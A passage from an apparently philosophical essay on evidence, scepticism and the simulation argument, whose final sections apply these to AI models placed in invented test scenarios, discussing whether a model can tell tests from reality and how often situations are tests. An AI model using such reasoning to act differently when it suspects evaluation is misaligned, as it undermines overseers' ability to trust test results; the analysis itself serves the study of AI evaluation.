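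The proviso matters because rival accounts of the world can have different priors, whereas Dr Evil and his duplicate agree completely about what the world contains. Both believe there is a base on the moon and a replica in a laboratory, so the plausibility of that world can't favour being one of them over the other. Elga accepts a default bias against the hypothesis that only a deluded brain exists, but not against being the duplicate.

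Elga illustrates this with a story that Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that a program called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats" is supplying their experiences. Elga thinks that if the man believes many of those brains are having exactly his experiences, he should be confident that he is one of them.

### Elga's argument with a coin

Uncertainty between two situations doesn't by itself require *equal* credence. To get that result, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, but they duplicate him however it lands. Al and the duplicate then wake up in states that neither can tell apart. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think on waking:

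1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10%.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should still be 10%.

By the second claim, "tails and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". By the third, so is "tails and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and since they add up to 90%, each is 45%. "Heads and I am Al" is a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and I am the duplicate". Al is therefore 50% confident that he is Al, the sum of 45% for tails and 5% for heads.

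The argument depends mostly on the third claim. Elga supports it with a version of the experiment in which only one of the two wakes up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes remembers being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, but in 100 runs of the experiment, about 90 of the people who reasoned this way would be wrong. Elga concludes that the memory is no evidence about the coin, because someone was going to wake up with it either way.

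Someone who thinks the memory is still slight evidence of being Al can resist this. Elga mentions an intermediate view, which he credits to Pryor, that credence in heads should be slightly above 10%. He rejects it because Al's total evidence about the coin is the same as it was the night before. But that is true only if waking with Al's memories gives Al no evidence about who he is, which is very close to what Elga set out to prove. A better reason to accept his answer is the count of 90 mistaken people in 100 runs.

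Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that adopting an indifference principle usually means confusing uncertainty with risk. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel knows the chances, but no chance process determines whether Dr Evil is the original or the duplicate. Elga's coin toss doesn't provide such a process, because it has nothing to do with whether Al is the original.

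Elga also admits to some discomfort with his conclusion. If he is right, Dr Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains that share his experiences, each of which will be tortured if it *does* surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of its own brains, and Dr Evil with millions.

### Which observers to count

Elga's principle covers only perfect duplicates, but Bostrom needs a rule that covers everyone with roughly human experiences. Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* (2003) shows that this wider rule can contradict itself. Suppose a woman knows that 90% of human-like beings are sims. She also remembers stubbing her toe one evening while listening to a bootleg recording, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom, and nobody else has had quite the same evening. Weatherson invents the word "suman" for anyone who is either a human who had such an evening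 or a sim who did not.

Since hardly anyone had such an evening, nearly all sims are sumans and nearly all humans are not. About 90% of human-like beings are therefore sumans. If she applies the rule to both words, she will be about 90% confident that she is a sim and equally confident that she is a suman. But she knows that she had the evening, so for her being a suman means being human, and she can't be 90% confident that she is a sim and also 90% confident that she is human.

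The obvious answer is that her memory of the evening is relevant to whether she is a suman but not to whether she is a sim. Bostrom's reply, *The simulation argument* (2005), discusses Weatherson's invented word. According to Birch's *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism* (2012), Bostrom agrees that the rule applies only before a person takes her particular evidence into account. That removes the contradiction, but Bostrom then has to maintain that the rest of her evidence is equally likely for a sim and a human.

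Weatherson doubts that we have any reason to believe this. We may have no idea whether an evening like hers is more common among sims, but having no idea whether two probabilities differ isn't a reason to think they are equal. He also suggests that a human who sees a table may have evidence that no sim has, such as the table itself or the stimulation of her eyes. He concludes that nobody has shown that it is irrational for a person to be very confident she is human, even if she knows that most human-like beings are sims.

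Chalmers replies to the suggestion about tables with a series of cases. In one, a reliable authority tells you that a drug is making half the world's population, chosen at random, hallucinate ordinary surroundings. If you then seem to see a cat, you should be only about 50% confident that it is there, even if you are unaffected and the cat is real. In another, you know that nine in ten zoo "zebras" are holograms, so you should be 90% confident that the one in front of you is a hologram. Chalmers thinks that knowing most people with your experiences are sims would undermine the evidence of a real table in the same way.

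These cases show that seeing a real cat needn't justify much confidence that a cat is there once you know how common the illusion is. But in each case, you learned how common it is from a source you have no reason to distrust. It is less clear that we could have such a source for the proportion of observers who are simulated.

### Signs of being unsimulated

Chalmers accounts for the rest of a person's evidence by distinguishing *sim signs*, features of experience that are more common among sims, from *nonsim signs*, which are more common among nonsims. He counts a being as humanlike only if its experiences share all the major signs of both kinds with ours. Only the fraction of sims among beings with the same signs matters, so a strong enough sign could reverse the result of a simple count.

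Suppose there are ten sims for each unsimulated person, and half the unsimulated people but only 1% of the sims have experiences with a certain feature. Then for each unsimulated person, there are on average 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 sims and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 unsimulated people with that feature. Someone who has it should therefore have a credence of 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%, that she is a sim, although 91% of all observers are sims. If sims couldn't be conscious, consciousness would be a perfect sign of being unsimulated. A dull life might be a weak sign of it, if simulators mostly want entertainment.

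Having created simulations could also be a sign that one isn't simulated. Someone who has just created a trillion sims, none of whom has any experience of creating sims, knows that she isn't one of them. But Chalmers points out that she could still be someone else's sim. If she pressed a red button to create a trillion people who each seem to press a green one, she can't be one of those people, but somebody pressing a green button may have created a trillion people who seem to press red ones.

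### Trusting some of the evidence

Birch questions how Bostrom can rely on physics. Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computing to support his three alternatives, but he can use the indifference principle only if we can't tell from our evidence whether we have real human hands. Birch finds it hard to see how anyone could know more about the computers of the far future than about her own hands.

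Bostrom might retreat to the weaker claim that either you are in a simulation or one of the three alternatives is true. You would then need to trust your evidence about computers only if you are outside a simulation. Birch answers with a modified DNA example, in which you hear that 60% of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers get reliable information. If you have no reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to believe the figure. If you do have such a reason, you have other evidence about your DNA, and the indifference principle no longer applies.

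Another possible reply is that a simulated computer can't be more powerful than the one running it, so the computers around us set a minimum for the power of those outside. Birch points out that a simulator only has to make a computer look powerful to whoever examines it. The true laws of physics might allow very few simulated people, each of whom seems to live in a world with almost unlimited computing power.

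Birch allows that Bostrom's argument could work if sims and unsimulated people had equally accurate evidence about computing, but sees no reason to think they do. That second claim is a little too strong for ancestor simulations, because a civilisation recreating its own past would want the simulated people to discover roughly the same physics that its ancestors did. But nobody knows what proportion of simulations would be faithful histories, and we can't find out by examining our own world, because it may be an unfaithful one.

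The physicist Sean Carroll has identified a more extreme problem of this kind in cosmology. Some theories predict that random particle collisions in an infinite space will produce infinitely many short-lived brains, called Boltzmann brains, some with experiences like ours. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, reports Carroll's view that believing one is a Boltzmann brain is "cognitively unstable". If I believe I am one, I have to regard my memories of physics lectures and telescope data as accidents, and then I have no reason to accept the theory that led me to that belief.

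The belief that we are Boltzmann brains could be true even though holding it undermines our reasons for it. A note that reads "a machine chose all these words at random" gives no reason to believe it, because anyone who does must regard the words as meaningless. A machine may still have chosen them. The belief's instability is a reason not to adopt it just because a theory supports it, and perhaps to doubt any theory on which most observers like us would be Boltzmann brains, but it doesn't directly show that we aren't Boltzmann brains.

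Godfrey-Smith thinks the simulation hypothesis is equally unstable, since someone who seriously suspects it should suspect that her memories and background knowledge are worthless too. Chalmers denies this because he thinks the objects in a simulated world are real, which would make most of a sim's beliefs about her surroundings true. But this doesn't answer Birch, because Bostrom's count depends on the computers outside the simulation, and a sim may know nothing about those even if she is right about every computer in her own world.

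Very small simulations would also cast doubt on a sim's beliefs about its own world. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines one that contains a single city, where travellers vanish at the boundary and come back with false memories. Chalmers replies that detailed memories of a trip to San Francisco have to come from somewhere, and that the obvious way to produce them is to simulate San Francisco. This makes small simulations of modern life harder to build than they seem, although it is less of an obstacle to one that lasts only a few minutes.

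### The debate since 2023

Godfrey-Smith also doubts that there are many humanlike sims. He suspects that consciousness depends on biological processes such as the electrical oscillations of neurons. A computer might represent these processes without having them. He questions why anyone would run so many simulations, and whether a simulation could copy a brain perfectly, down to the timing of each cell.

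Chalmers answers that a sim needn't copy anyone perfectly. Real neurons are noisy, and a neuron that fired a femtosecond later would still belong to a normal human being. Simulators might have the same scientific reasons for simulating universes that people now have for simulating weather. On consciousness, he thinks the pattern of activity matters more than the material, but he accepts that the biological view may be right. He then asks Godfrey-Smith to give only 10% credence to the claim that conscious humanlike sims are possible, and 10% to the claim that unsimulated beings create many of them. If the two claims are independent, there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are sims, which he considers enough to take the hypothesis seriously.

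In his rejoinder, *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) explains that he is mainly attacking the usual reasons for thinking that a mind can run on any material. Refuting those reasons wouldn't show that the conclusion is false, but it would weaken the support for a 10% credence in conscious sims. The dispute matters less for brains in vats, which are biological. However, Bostrom's count mostly supports the hypothesis that we are fully simulated, brains included, because such sims would probably be easier to make in large numbers.

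### Weighing numbers against simplicity

Elga's proviso suggests a two-stage calculation. An agent first assigns credence to each account of what the world is like, and may give more to simpler accounts. It then divides the credence for each account equally among the observers in that account who share the agent's experiences.

Suppose a woman is 90% confident that nobody ever runs simulations and 10% confident that there are ten sims with her experiences for each unsimulated person who has them. Her credence in being a sim is 0.1 × 10/11, or about 9%. With a trillion sims instead of ten, it rises only to almost 10%. On this method, her credence in being a sim can't exceed the credence she already had that the world contains sims, however many there are.

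But simplicity may give little reason to prefer one of those two accounts over the other, because both can have the same laws of nature and differ only in what people do once they have powerful computers. The twenty-bit penalty in the earlier example was for adding a host world on top of ours, whereas here the host world may have our physics. The full penalty applies again if the simulators' physics is quite different from ours.

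The number of observers and simplicity conflict more directly if worlds with more observers are more probable. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin while a woman sleeps, and creates nine simulated duplicates of her only if it lands tails. If she still gives tails 50% when she wakes, her credence in being a sim is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. If she instead gives equal credence to each of the eleven observers she might be, one on heads and ten on tails, it is 9/11, or about 82%. Elga's principle is compatible with both answers because it applies only to observers in the same world, and philosophers disagree about which is right.

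Under the second method, the number of observers can outweigh a theory's simplicity. A world that started out a million times less probable would end up more probable if it contained a trillion times as many observers like her. But the method would also lead her to believe whichever theory contains the most people like herself, even if nobody had tested it.

A preference for simplicity can also offset the number of sims within a single world. A program in Solomonoff's theory has to output one observer's data, so it must locate that observer in the world. Suppose this takes four more bits for a sim than for an unsimulated person, because the program also has to find the computer and decode its memory. Each sim then gets a sixteenth of an unsimulated person's weight. With ten sims for each unsimulated person, the odds of being a sim are 10 to 16, which is a credence of about 38% instead of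 91%. With a billion sims for each unsimulated person, the odds are still about a thousand to one in favour of being a sim even if each sim takes twenty more bits. Anyone who reasons this way has to reject Elga's principle, because they give unequal credence to being different observers in the same world who have exactly the same experiences.

To settle on a credence, an agent would therefore need to know how probable each account of the world is before counting observers, and how many observers in each share the agent's experiences, including any signs of being simulated or not. It would also need to know whether a larger population makes a world more probable, and whether all observers in one world deserve equal weight. The developers of an AI model could count what share of its episodes are tests, but nobody can make a comparable count of worlds. Even someone who had counted every observer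 in her own world would still have to decide how to weigh them.

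## Whether the evidence, or the world described, is really the same

Most of the replies so far accept that a person who sees her hand and a handless brain in a vat have the same evidence, and look for something else that favours the hand. Timothy Williamson and John McDowell instead think that the person who sees her hand has evidence or reasons that the brain lacks. Hilary Putnam and David Chalmers accept that the experiences match, but Putnam argues that a lifelong brain in a vat cannot even think that it is one, and Chalmers argues that such a brain is not mostly wrong about its surroundings.

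### Evidence as knowledge

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. A woman looking at her hand in good light knows that she has a hand, so that fact is part of her evidence. A handless brain can know at most that it seems to have a hand. This is a form of *evidence externalism*, the view that an agent's evidence can depend on facts outside its mind.

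Suppose the woman and the brain both start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real-world hypothesis over the handless-brain hypothesis. If their evidence is only that they seem to have hands, both stay at 1,000 to 1. But if the woman's evidence is that she has a hand, that evidence has zero probability under the handless-brain hypothesis, so her probability for that hypothesis falls to zero. The brain stays at 1,000 to 1, even though its experiences and priors are the same as hers and neither can tell that their evidence differs.

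McDowell starts from perception instead. He holds that when the woman sees her hand, the hand itself is open to her view, and she couldn't be in that state without a hand. Someone who hallucinates a hand is in a different state, though she can't tell it apart from seeing one. McDowell denies that a person gets her reason from an inner state common to both cases.

Christopher Peacocke uses a similar view to argue that we can know we aren't in a simulation. Chalmers describes the argument in *The Simulation Hypothesis*. I see a cube, and by seeing it I know that it is a cube. I can work out by philosophical reflection that if it is a cube, I am not in a simulation, because a simulated cube isn't a cube. So I know I am not in a simulation. Chalmers thinks that if someone has always lived in a simulation, the cubes she sees *are* cubes.

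Williamson rejects a natural argument that the brain and the woman must have the same evidence. The argument is that if their evidence differed, the brain could notice that its evidence wasn't what a person with hands would have and conclude that something was wrong, which it can't do. He replies that this assumes we can always tell what our evidence is, and he uses gradual changes to show that we can't. For example, the sky darkens so slowly that nobody can tell one second of an evening from the next. If situations that a person can't tell apart always gave her the same evidence, her evidence would stay the same from each second to the next, and so from six o'clock until midnight. But her evidence about the sky at midnight is obviously different, so it must have changed at some point without her being able to tell.

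This seems right as far as it goes, but the change from one second to the next is tiny. To answer the sceptic, Williamson needs a difference in evidence as large as the one between having a hand and merely seeming to have one. The gradual case defeats one argument that the evidence is the same, but it doesn't give us a reason to count the hand as part of the woman's evidence.

### The demon's victim

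Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer (1983) described a case that makes evidence externalism hard to accept. A demon has deceived someone since birth, but she has always had exactly your experiences, seems to remember everything you remember and reasons just as carefully. If you are not deceived, you know that you have hands, while she doesn't know that she has hands. But she seems just as justified as you are in believing it.

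Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem. It first arose for *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified only if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* gives the argument in three lines:

1. The victim's beliefs are as justified as ours.
2. The processes that produce her beliefs are wholly unreliable.
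3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

The first line also causes trouble for anyone who thinks that only knowledge justifies a belief, since the victim's belief that she has hands is false and so isn't knowledge. Cohen accepts the line on the grounds that a person whose belief fits the available evidence "is not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken". Anyone who says that the victim reasons badly should be able to show where, but her reasoning is the same as ours.

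Alvin Goldman, a reliabilist, tried to account for the case by distinguishing two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified only if a reliable process produced it, and weakly justified if the process is unreliable but the believer is blameless. On this view, the victim has weak justification and we have strong justification. Laurence BonJour objected that the victim seems *at least* as justified as we are, while Goldman gives her only a lesser kind of justification.

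A bolder externalist answer is that the victim is blameless but not justified. Suppose a nurse injects a patient with the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial. She shouldn't have given that drug, but she has an excellent excuse. Williamson thinks the victim has the same sort of excuse for her beliefs. This fits what Littlejohn, in *A justification for excuses*, calls the knowledge view of justification, on which a belief is justified if and only if it is knowledge. *The Externalist's Demon* (2009) offers an explanation of why we are inclined to call the victim justified: defending a person from criticism is very different from defending what she believes, and Cohen's case may call only for the first.

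This explains our reluctance to blame the victim, but she seems to be more than blameless. Robert Audi compares her with someone brainwashed into a belief. Neither is to blame, but the victim has responded sensibly to the evidence she had.

Williamson can address this difference by distinguishing three norms of belief. The primary norm is to believe only what you know. The secondary norm is to be disposed to follow the primary one. The tertiary norm is to believe what someone with that disposition would believe in your situation. The victim satisfies this third norm. Williamson argues that satisfying it excuses a belief without justifying it, since some beliefs that satisfy it are intuitively unjustified. Dykstra objects in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?* that those beliefs don't satisfy the norm once we state it more carefully, so Williamson needs another reason to deny that satisfying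 it justifies a belief.

*The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* defends a middle position, on which evidence includes publicly known facts about the world, such as the results scientists cite, but isn't limited to what a person knows. The victim therefore lacks some of our evidence but can still have many justified beliefs. This is easier to accept than the view that all her beliefs are unjustified. However, our additional evidence may still make us better justified than she is, and BonJour would have the same complaint about that.

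### An agent that cannot tell which case it is in

Suppose a woman seriously wonders whether she is in a simulation and asks an evidence externalist what to think. He can tell her that her evidence rules out the simulation if she sees a hand, but not if she only seems to see one. She wants to know, though, whether she really sees one. Her simulated counterpart would ask the same question, get the same advice and have the same difficulty applying it.

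The externalist can fairly reply that people often know things without being able to prove that they know them. If he is right, a woman who sees her hand may know that she isn't a handless brain, and a sceptic is wrong to say that nobody could ever know this. But she still has no way to adjust her confidence to her situation, because any method based on how things seem to her would make a handless brain with the same experiences equally confident.

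The reply is less useful when she has a particular reason for suspicion. A visitor who knows about Chalmers's hologram zebras shouldn't be very confident that she is seeing a real one, even if she is. Chalmers points out that most externalists can accept this, because they agree that other evidence can undermine the evidence of sight. On Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's more radical view, the visitor may still *know* that the animal is a zebra, although it is unreasonable for her to believe it. Even on that view, someone who knew that 90% of beings with experiences like hers were simulated would be unreasonable to believe that she wasn't.

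Chalmers acknowledges that his full case against Peacocke depends on the simulation argument, which is meant to show that a simulation is a serious possibility. If it isn't, the zebra comparison doesn't apply and Peacocke's position is much stronger. Evidence externalism is therefore most helpful to people who have no special reason to doubt their surroundings.

### Putnam's argument

Putnam questions whether a brain in a vat can have the thought the sceptic wants us to consider. He relies on *content externalism*, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and causal history. His best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same experiences when they talk about "water", but the first is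 talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagines a universe that has only ever contained brains in vats and the computers connected to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* examines his argument and several attempts to repair it. In outline, it goes:

1. My word "brain" refers to brains only if my uses of it have the right causal connection to brains, and the same goes for "vat".
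2. The words of a lifelong brain in a vat have no such connection to brains or vats.
3. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't thinking that it is a brain in a vat. Its words might refer to the experiences the computer gives it, to the electrical impulses that cause them, or to parts of the program.
4. What it does think is false. It doesn't have the experience of being a brain in a vat, and it isn't a part of the program.
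5. So if I am a lifelong brain in a vat, my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false.
6. If I am not one, and I speak ordinary English, the sentence is false too.
7. So the sentence is false either way.

The brain couldn't say anything without its vat, which may seem to contradict line 2. Putnam replies that every word the brain uses depends on the vat in this way, so the dependence can't make "vat" in particular refer to vats.

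The argument shows that a sentence is false when I say it, but I wanted to know whether I am in a vat. Anthony Brueckner pointed out in 1986 that getting from one to the other takes an extra premise:

My sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true if and only if I am not a brain in a vat.

Any speaker can say this truly about her own language. But if I am in a vat, its last few words refer to images or parts of a program, so I have proved only that I am not one of those. If I take those words in their ordinary English sense, I am assuming that I speak ordinary English and therefore that I am not in a vat.

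Brueckner later suggested that I can know the premise just by understanding my own language, whatever language it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that I would then know that the premise states a truth, but not which truth. Similarly, a lost hiker who says "I am here" can be certain that her sentence is true without knowing where she is.

A common complaint is that if Putnam were right, we couldn't know what our own words mean. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (1992) argues that a causal theory of reference needn't have this consequence, but that Putnam can't avoid it because of how he argues for the theory.

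The philosopher Ted Warfield tried to argue from thoughts instead of words. His argument is that I think that water is wet, and a brain in a vat in an otherwise empty world can't think that, so I am not such a brain. Warfield says I can know both premises without investigating the world. But if the thought requires real water, I could then discover that water exists just by noticing what I am thinking. The Stanford entry rejects this sort of consequence as absurd, and concludes that I can't know what such a thought is about unless I already have reason to believe I am not in a vat.

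The entry's own version uses a premise from the sceptic who relies on closure, namely that I know having a body would rule out being a brain in a vat. To know that, I need the concept of a brain in a vat. If Putnam is right, a lifelong brain in a vat doesn't have this concept. So if the sceptic's premise is true, I am not such a brain, and I can come to know this by working through the argument. This avoids assuming what I am trying to prove, but the sceptic can restate the hypothesis in different words.

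### Neutral words

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, suggests how to restate the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis. He calls a person "envatted" if her cognitive system gets its inputs from, and sends its outputs to, a world that someone has simulated on a computer. Twin Earth shows that the reference of "water" depends on the speaker's surroundings, but the same doesn't seem true of "friend", "action" or "computer", since a friend on Twin Earth is still a friend. If all the words in Chalmers's definition are like this, someone who has always been in a vat can truly think "I am envatted", even if she can't truly think "I am a brain in a vat".

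Chalmers compares this with the film *The Matrix*. I can perhaps prove that I am not in the Matrix, because that name refers to a particular system in a film I have seen, but this doesn't prove that I am not in some other computer simulation. Putnam's argument therefore doesn't rule out the simulation hypothesis if we describe the computer by what it does.

Briesen (2008), in *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, accepts Olaf Müller's improved version of Putnam's argument. If brains don't exist, I am not a brain in a vat. If they do, my word "brain" refers to them, whereas the word of a lifelong brain in a vat doesn't, so again I am not one. A brain in a vat could go through the same steps, but it would correctly conclude that it wasn't what *it* calls a brain in a vat. Briesen thinks this defeats the standard sceptical argument. It doesn't help someone who worries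 that she is envatted in Chalmers's sense.

### Tables made of computation

Chalmers agrees that we can't rule out being in a lifelong simulation. He denies that it would make most of our beliefs false, and reaches this conclusion by combining three other claims:

- Physical processes consist, at a deeper level, of computation.
- Beings outside our space and time created the physical world.
- Our minds are outside physical space and time but interact with things inside it.

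None of these claims implies that there are no tables. Physicists already say that tables consist of particles and fields that behave very strangely, and we still believe that tables exist. Many religious people accept the second claim, and Descartes accepted something like the third.

For us to have always been in a simulation would just mean that all three are true and that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world. Chalmers concludes that the simulation hypothesis is a claim about what tables are ultimately made of and where they came from, so someone who accepts it should still believe in tables.

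People who had always lived inside a simulation would use "storm" for certain events in the computer and "wet" for what those events do to simulated coats. This is a reply to the objection that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Chalmers doesn't claim that it makes us wet if we live outside the simulation, where we use "storm" for something else. He argues that if computation could underlie real physics, then any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could do so too, provided that it causes people's experiences in the right way. The type of machine doesn't matter, nor does whether somebody designed the computation as a simulation.

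Chalmers suggests that a brain in a dark laboratory might be right that it is walking in the sun, though it seems badly mistaken. He asks us to suppose that Descartes was right and our minds are outside space. An angel who looked at your mind would see no sun shining on it, but you might still be right that you were out in the sun, because that depends on the body and surroundings your mind is connected to.

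Terry Horgan objects that we directly grasp what spatial relations are, and that nothing in the computer stands in those relations. A belief that the lamp is to the left of the vase would then be false in a simulation. Chalmers replies by comparing space with colour. Apples don't have the simple, primitive redness that experience seems to present, but they are still red, because they have whatever property plays the role of redness. Relativity suggests that space isn't quite as it appears either. On Chalmers's view, space is whatever plays a certain role in how things move, how they affect each other and how we perceive them, and relations in a computer could play that role.

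Peacocke doubts that this role is enough. He imagines a two-dimensional world of sounds that can also move up and down in pitch, and that affect each other only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then does much of what a third dimension of space would do, but he thinks it still isn't one. Chalmers answers that if we found out that differences in pitch had always given us our experiences of, say, height, we would say we had discovered what height is. That seems plausible, though it depends on defining space partly in terms of experience, which Peacocke considers circular.

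If Chalmers is right, the sceptic's argument from underdetermination has a new problem, because the underdetermination principle applies only to claims that can't both be true. "I have hands" and "I have always been in a simulation" can both be true if my hands consist of computation, so evidence that doesn't favour one over the other can still justify believing that I have hands.

Chalmers also thinks Berkeley was closer to the truth than most of his critics. A God who keeps track of a whole world in his mind is running something like a simulation, and people connected to it would have real tables. Berkeley concluded that tables are real by identifying them with ideas, a step Chalmers rejects.

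### Partial simulations

Chalmers's conclusion applies fully only to a lifelong simulation of a whole world. In other kinds of simulation, he thinks we would be right about some things and wrong about others.

| Situation | Mostly true beliefs | Mostly false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong simulation of a whole world | Everyday beliefs about present and past | Some beliefs about what the world ultimately consists of |
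| Lifelong simulation of one area, extended as the person moves | Nearby things | Distant things |
| Person and simulation both created recently, with false memories | Present surroundings | The past |
| Ordinary life followed by a recent move into a simulation | The past | Present surroundings |

In *The Truman Show*, a man grows up without knowing that his town is a set for a television show and his neighbours are actors. On Chalmers's view, Truman is worse off than someone in *The Matrix*, though people usually find *The Matrix* more disturbing. Truman's furniture is real, but he is badly wrong about his neighbours and about everything outside the set.

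Other minds are another exception. Grace Helton argues that many simulations may contain only one conscious person, because they would be cheaper or more ethical to run, and that life in one would be much worse. A simulated table can be real because of its structure, but a friend who behaves like a conscious person without being one lacks something important. Chalmers accepts that this would be very bad, but points out that such simulations hold few conscious people. If a million of them hold one each and a single shared simulation holds a billion, the shared one has a thousand times as many.

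### The recently envatted person

Suppose someone put you into a simulation yesterday without your knowing, and you now seem to be gambling in Las Vegas. According to Chalmers, your belief that you are in Las Vegas is false, because you have spent your life in the outside world and your words and thoughts are still about things there. When you say "Las Vegas", you refer to the city in Nevada, but you are in a laboratory in Tucson. If you had always been in the simulation, the name would refer to the simulated city, and your belief would be true.

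Briesen thinks a sceptic should therefore use this case. In his version, aliens put your brain in a vat five minutes ago and then destroyed the Earth. You can fully understand the hypothesis because you have had the right contact with brains and vats. If it is true, nearly everything you believe about your present surroundings is false. Briesen adds that your words would eventually refer to things in the simulation, but not within a few minutes.

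The sceptic has to give up part of her conclusion to make this move. If a keeper at the Berlin Zoo petted a tiger last week, that is still true whatever happened to your brain five minutes ago. But Briesen doubts that you could use what you know about the past to rule out the hypothesis. You might remember some scientists telling you yesterday that nobody would be able to keep a brain alive in a vat for another fifty years. A computer able to give you all your present experiences could probably alter your memories too, so that conversation may never have happened.

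His own answer relies on simplicity. Let A be whatever explains ordinary perception, B whatever explains the occasional hallucination, and C the story about the aliens and their computer. The ordinary explanation of your experiences needs A and B. The recent-envatment explanation needs A and B for your earlier life and C for the last five minutes. If the three are independent, the second explanation has a probability of

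P(A) × P(B) × P(C),

which is lower than P(A) × P(B) as long as C isn't certain. Chalmers had already suggested that recent envatment is a more complicated hypothesis because it needs two mechanisms. Briesen's calculation is supposed to show, without relying on experience, that the additional mechanism makes it less probable.

A and B could both be true even if the aliens had taken your brain. Briesen makes the two explanations incompatible by adding to each the claim that it lists everything needed to explain your experiences. His argument then depends almost entirely on the assumption that this added claim is no more probable for recent envatment than for ordinary life.

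Suppose A and B are both true in 1,000 cases, and C is also true in 700 of them. The ordinary explanation, that A and B are true and C is not, holds in the other 300. The explanation with the additional mechanism is therefore more than twice as probable as the ordinary one, even though A and B together are more common than A, B and C together.

Briesen's conclusion follows only if recent envatment is less likely than not, given everything else. That is a very reasonable assumption for most people, since nobody has heard of a case. But it is an assumption about the prior probability, and counting the parts of an explanation doesn't establish it. Briesen mentions a different assumption that he hasn't defended, that an explanation of several unlike things must be a conjunction of separate explanations.

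### An AI system in a test

Developers train large language models mostly on text people have written about the real world. Testers may then put a model into an invented situation, such as a hospital with made-up patients, staff and emails. The model seems to be in much the same position as the recently envatted person. It learned its words outside the test, and most of what it would naturally conclude about its present surroundings is false.

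This assumes that the model's words refer to something. A child who has never seen a tiger can talk about tigers because she learned the word from people whose use of it traces back to the animals. The model's use of the word also traces back to them, through what people have written. People disagree about whether that is enough for the model to have thoughts, but if it has thoughts about tigers, they are presumably about the animals, not anything in a test.

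Suppose an email in the test says that a patient will die unless someone changes her medication by noon, and the model concludes that a patient is in danger. There is no patient, and Chalmers's argument would make the model's belief true only if the model had always used "patient" for simulated patients. Even if the model has no beliefs, the sentence it writes is not true in ordinary English.

Unlike a person in a vat, the model has no earlier life to remember. That doesn't seem to matter, because what a word refers to depends on how the speaker came to use it, not on whether she remembers learning it. Someone with amnesia can still refer to tigers. A person who stayed in a vat for years might gradually come to refer to simulated things, but if the model's parameters don't change during the test, it can pick up new uses of words only from the conversation.

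A better objection is that developers often continue a model's training in artificial settings, with mock files, invented tasks and other models playing the users, so "patient" may have come to refer partly to simulated patients. This could happen if a model learned a word only in such settings. But a medical student who practises on dummies doesn't start to mean dummies when she says "patient", and the model, like her, learned the word from text about real people before it practised.

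Some things in a test are real. If the model deletes a test file, for example, it has deleted a real file. The model can also be right about the code it runs and the text it reads. Its mistakes are mainly about what the code and text are connected to, such as who sent an email, whether any money has moved and whether anyone will suffer. If the testers make up new documents whenever the model asks for them, the test also resembles Chalmers's simulation of one area that its operators extend as needed. One difference is that the model's words already referred to things in the outside world before the test began.

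Putnam's argument can't reassure the model either. People have written a great deal about testing AI systems, so a model trained on that text can have the concept of a test and correctly suspect that it is in one. Briesen's argument is weaker for AI models than for people, because they are often tested. If 700 of 1,000 otherwise similar situations were tests, the simpler explanation, that the model was talking to a real user, would be true in only 300.

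By contrast, an AI system that had learned everything it knew inside one simulated warehouse might well use "shelf" to mean the simulated shelves, and most of its beliefs about them could be true. Chalmers mentions artificial creatures of roughly this kind, whose minds run on different rules from the physics of their world. If they became scientists, they would correctly conclude that their minds weren't part of the physical world around them. If developers then connected the warehouse system to a real warehouse without telling it, it would mistake the real shelves for the simulated ones it had always known, the reverse of the recently envatted person's mistake.

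## What an agent that cannot tell should do, and what a test of it shows

An AI system that can't tell real shelves from simulated ones will stack both in the same way. An agent acts according to its *policy*, a rule that fixes its action, or its chances of each action, for every history of observations. If a simulation and the real world give it the same history, its policy gives the same chances in both. The agent can't follow the instruction "be reckless in simulations and careful in reality", because it can't observe which half applies. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the coin is just as likely to make it careful in the simulation and reckless in reality as the reverse.

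Game theorists call a group of situations that a player can't tell apart an *information set*. A strategy gives the player the same chance of taking each action in every situation in the set. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models AI testing by putting decisions made in simulation and in reality into the same information set. This requires the system to forget whether anyone has tested it before. If it knew that testers always ran exactly two tests, and it remembered two, it would know that the third situation was real.

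The agent must also be the same in both situations. If testers test one version of a model and release another, the versions may act differently on identical observations. Even if evidence externalism is right that a woman who sees her hand has better evidence than a handless brain, the two will act alike as long as their policies respond only to how things seem.

### When a harmful act is worth the risk

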